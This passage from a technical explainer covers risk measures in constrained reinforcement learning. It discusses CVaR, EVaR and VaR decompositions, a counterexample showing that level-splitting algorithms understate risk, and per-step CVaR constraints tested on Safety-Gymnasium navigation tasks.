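The solution is to let the policy remember the reserve from the minimisation formula. Let x be the reserve that is left after the costs so far, and let w(s, x) be the lowest expected overrun from situation s. At the end of the episode the overrun is −x if the reserve is negative, and 0 otherwise. Before that, with undiscounted costs,

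w(s, x) = min over actions of Σ P(next situation) × w(next situation, x − cost of the step).

The lowest CVaR is then the minimum over t of t + w(s₀, t)/(1−α), where s₀ is the starting situation. In the example:

| Starting reserve | Expected overrun in Q if the car gambles | If it pays 6 | Lowest bill at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.225 | 1 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0 | 6 |

The best starting reserve is 6. If a car reaches Q with 6 still in reserve, the safe option is better, so the car keeps to the plan.

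The same device works for a limit on CVaR. For a fixed t, CVaR(C) is at most d if E[(C − t)⁺] is at most (1−α)(d − t), which is an ordinary limit on an expected cost. Randomising between two policies that meet this condition with the same t therefore keeps CVaR within the limit. P and Q cannot be mixed this way at a limit of 5 because they need different values of t.

Godbout and Durand report in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) that many researchers consider this approach inefficient, because the running total adds a continuous, unbounded state variable. That objection is weaker for safety costs. If each incident adds 1 to the total and an episode has at most H steps, an undiscounted total has only H + 1 possible values. With finely graded or discounted costs, the designer has to approximate the total.

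### Splitting the risk level

Researchers tried to avoid the running total by tracking the risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose situation s arises with probability pₛ, and the adversary multiplies that probability by rₛ. Then

CVaR(C) = max over r of Σ pₛ rₛ × (CVaR of C in s at level 1 − (1−α)rₛ).

The factors must lie between 0 and 1/(1−α), and the new probabilities pₛrₛ must sum to 1. Making a situation less likely leaves the adversary more of the allowance to use within it, so the level there rises. In the coin toss, the adversary's best factors are 1.9 for P and 0.1 for Q. The level in Q rises to 0.995, where its CVaR is 50, so the formula gives 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.25.

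This decomposition is correct for a policy that doesn't depend on the risk level. In 2015, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone turned it into an algorithm for finding the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each situation and level. Many later papers built on their method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can give the wrong answer however finely one divides the levels.

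Their counterexample has a single decision and a level of α = 0.5. This version is stated in costs, with 100 added to each, which doesn't affect the argument. A fair coin decides between two situations. In one, the cost is 90. In the other, the policy can either pay 100 for certain or take a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Over the whole problem, paying has a CVaR of 100 and gambling has a CVaR of 114, so the lowest possible value is 100, but the algorithm reports 96.

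The error comes from the order of the choices. In reality the designer fixes a policy and the adversary then picks the worst factors for it. The algorithm makes the adversary pick first, so the designer can choose a policy to suit those factors, even though no single policy suits every choice of factors. The reported risk can therefore be too low but never too high, which is the wrong direction for an error in a safety constraint. With a limit of 98, the algorithm would report that a suitable policy exists when none does.

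Godbout and Durand traced the failure to policies whose actions depend on the tracked level. When the algorithm evaluates such a policy, it lets the adversary vary the level, and the policy's actions change with it, but in a real episode the policy follows one fixed plan. The calculation is exact only if the levels the adversary would choose against that plan match those that produced it. They also construct a problem in which no single level-dependent policy is optimal for every starting level. A better algorithm can't fix this, so they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Neither result affects methods that carry the running total.

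For EVaR the situation was worse. Ni and Lai had proposed a similar decomposition in 2022, and Hau and colleagues showed that it can understate the risk even of a fixed policy. They give a corrected formula in which the adversary divides one allowance of relative entropy between the first step and the average of what follows. It evaluates fixed policies correctly, but fails for optimisation for the same reason as the CVaR version. (The search over entropic problems avoids the difficulty.)

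VaR has a decomposition that works for both purposes. Give each situation s its own permitted probability ζₛ of exceeding the threshold, with Σ pₛζₛ at most 0.05. Then

VaR(C) = min over ζ of { max over s of (VaR of C in s at level 1 − ζₛ) }.

Under VaR, the policy and the split are both chosen to lower the reported risk. There is no adversary, so the designer can choose them in either order. Hau and colleagues trace the difference between VaR and CVaR to this. It gives VaR a real computational advantage, which comes from the same leniency that makes VaR insensitive to severity.

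### Limits on the risk of a step

A constraint can also apply a risk measure to the cost of individual steps. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, take this approach. For costs, an *optimized certainty equivalent* has the form

ρ(C) = min over t of { t + E[g(C − t)] },

where g is a function that says how heavily to count costs beyond the reserve. With g(x) = x⁺/(1−α) this is CVaR, and with g(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β it is the entropic measure, so the class includes measures that aren't coherent.

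Lee and colleagues measure a distribution called the *occupancy measure*. It describes a step drawn at random from the pooled steps of many episodes, with later steps less likely in proportion to the discount. The constraint limits the CVaR of that step's cost, multiplied by 1/(1−γ) to put it on the scale of a discounted total. It therefore limits the average cost of the worst 5% of steps, wherever they occur, instead of the worst 5% of episodes.

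Suppose episodes have 100 steps, costs are undiscounted, and an unsafe step costs 1. The multiplier is then 100:

| Policy | Expected total | CVaR of the total | 100 × CVaR of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe step in every episode | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The per-step measure is the same for both policies, because 1% of the pooled steps are unsafe in each case. But it is never below the CVaR of the cumulative cost, because an adversary who makes an episode up to 20 times as likely also makes each of its steps up to 20 times as likely. A policy that meets the per-step constraint therefore also meets the same limit on its total cost.

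If each step's cost is either 0 or 1, the CVaR of a step's cost is the share of unsafe steps divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, limiting CVaR is the same as limiting expected cost 20 times more strictly. CVaR has a distinct effect only when costs vary in size, as when the cost is how far a car exceeds the speed limit.

Working with steps makes the mathematics simpler. For a fixed t, the constraint is an ordinary limit on an expected discounted sum, so existing algorithms apply without a running total in the state. *Strong duality* means that replacing the constraint with a penalty on the reward, at the best weight, gives the same optimal reward as the constrained problem. Lee and colleagues prove it for each fixed t, provided that some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin. If this holds for all t in a suitable set around the best one, maximising over t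 as well gives the true optimum. When a neural network represents the policy, the error is larger the less accurately the network can represent policies in general.

They leave open whether strong duality holds without these conditions. In practice nobody knows the suitable set, so the algorithm searches over t in small steps, and the convergence theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point. The algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from all its iterations. Because CVaR is concave here too, a user who drew a new policy for each episode could exceed the limit even if every policy met it.

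Lee and colleagues tested the method on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with small random disturbances added to every action. In four navigation tasks they compared it with PPO, a standard training algorithm, run without any constraint. The figures are averages over the last ten episodes:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, their method | Reward, PPO | Reward, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
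| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The method removed all recorded violations but lost nearly 90% of the reward in the Button task. In Push it earned more reward than unconstrained PPO. Ten episodes are too few to reveal much about the tail, since a policy that causes harm in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of causing none in ten. The navigation costs are also 0 or 1 at each step, and for such costs a CVaR constraint amounts to a tighter limit on expected cost. The table doesn't include a comparison with PPO under such a limit, which would show whether the risk measure contributed anything. Lee and colleagues do say that no PPO-based constrained method in the benchmark's published results reached zero cost.

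Their experiments with speed limits are a better test, because speed varies continuously. The learned t settled at the upper quantile of the trained robots' speeds, as the minimisation formula predicts, and the rewards became steadier during training. This is evidence that the algorithm handles the tail of per-step speeds. But a robot that is usually slow and occasionally spends a whole episode at high speed could produce the same pool of speeds as one that speeds up briefly in every episode. A designer who cares about the difference still has to measure the total for each episode.
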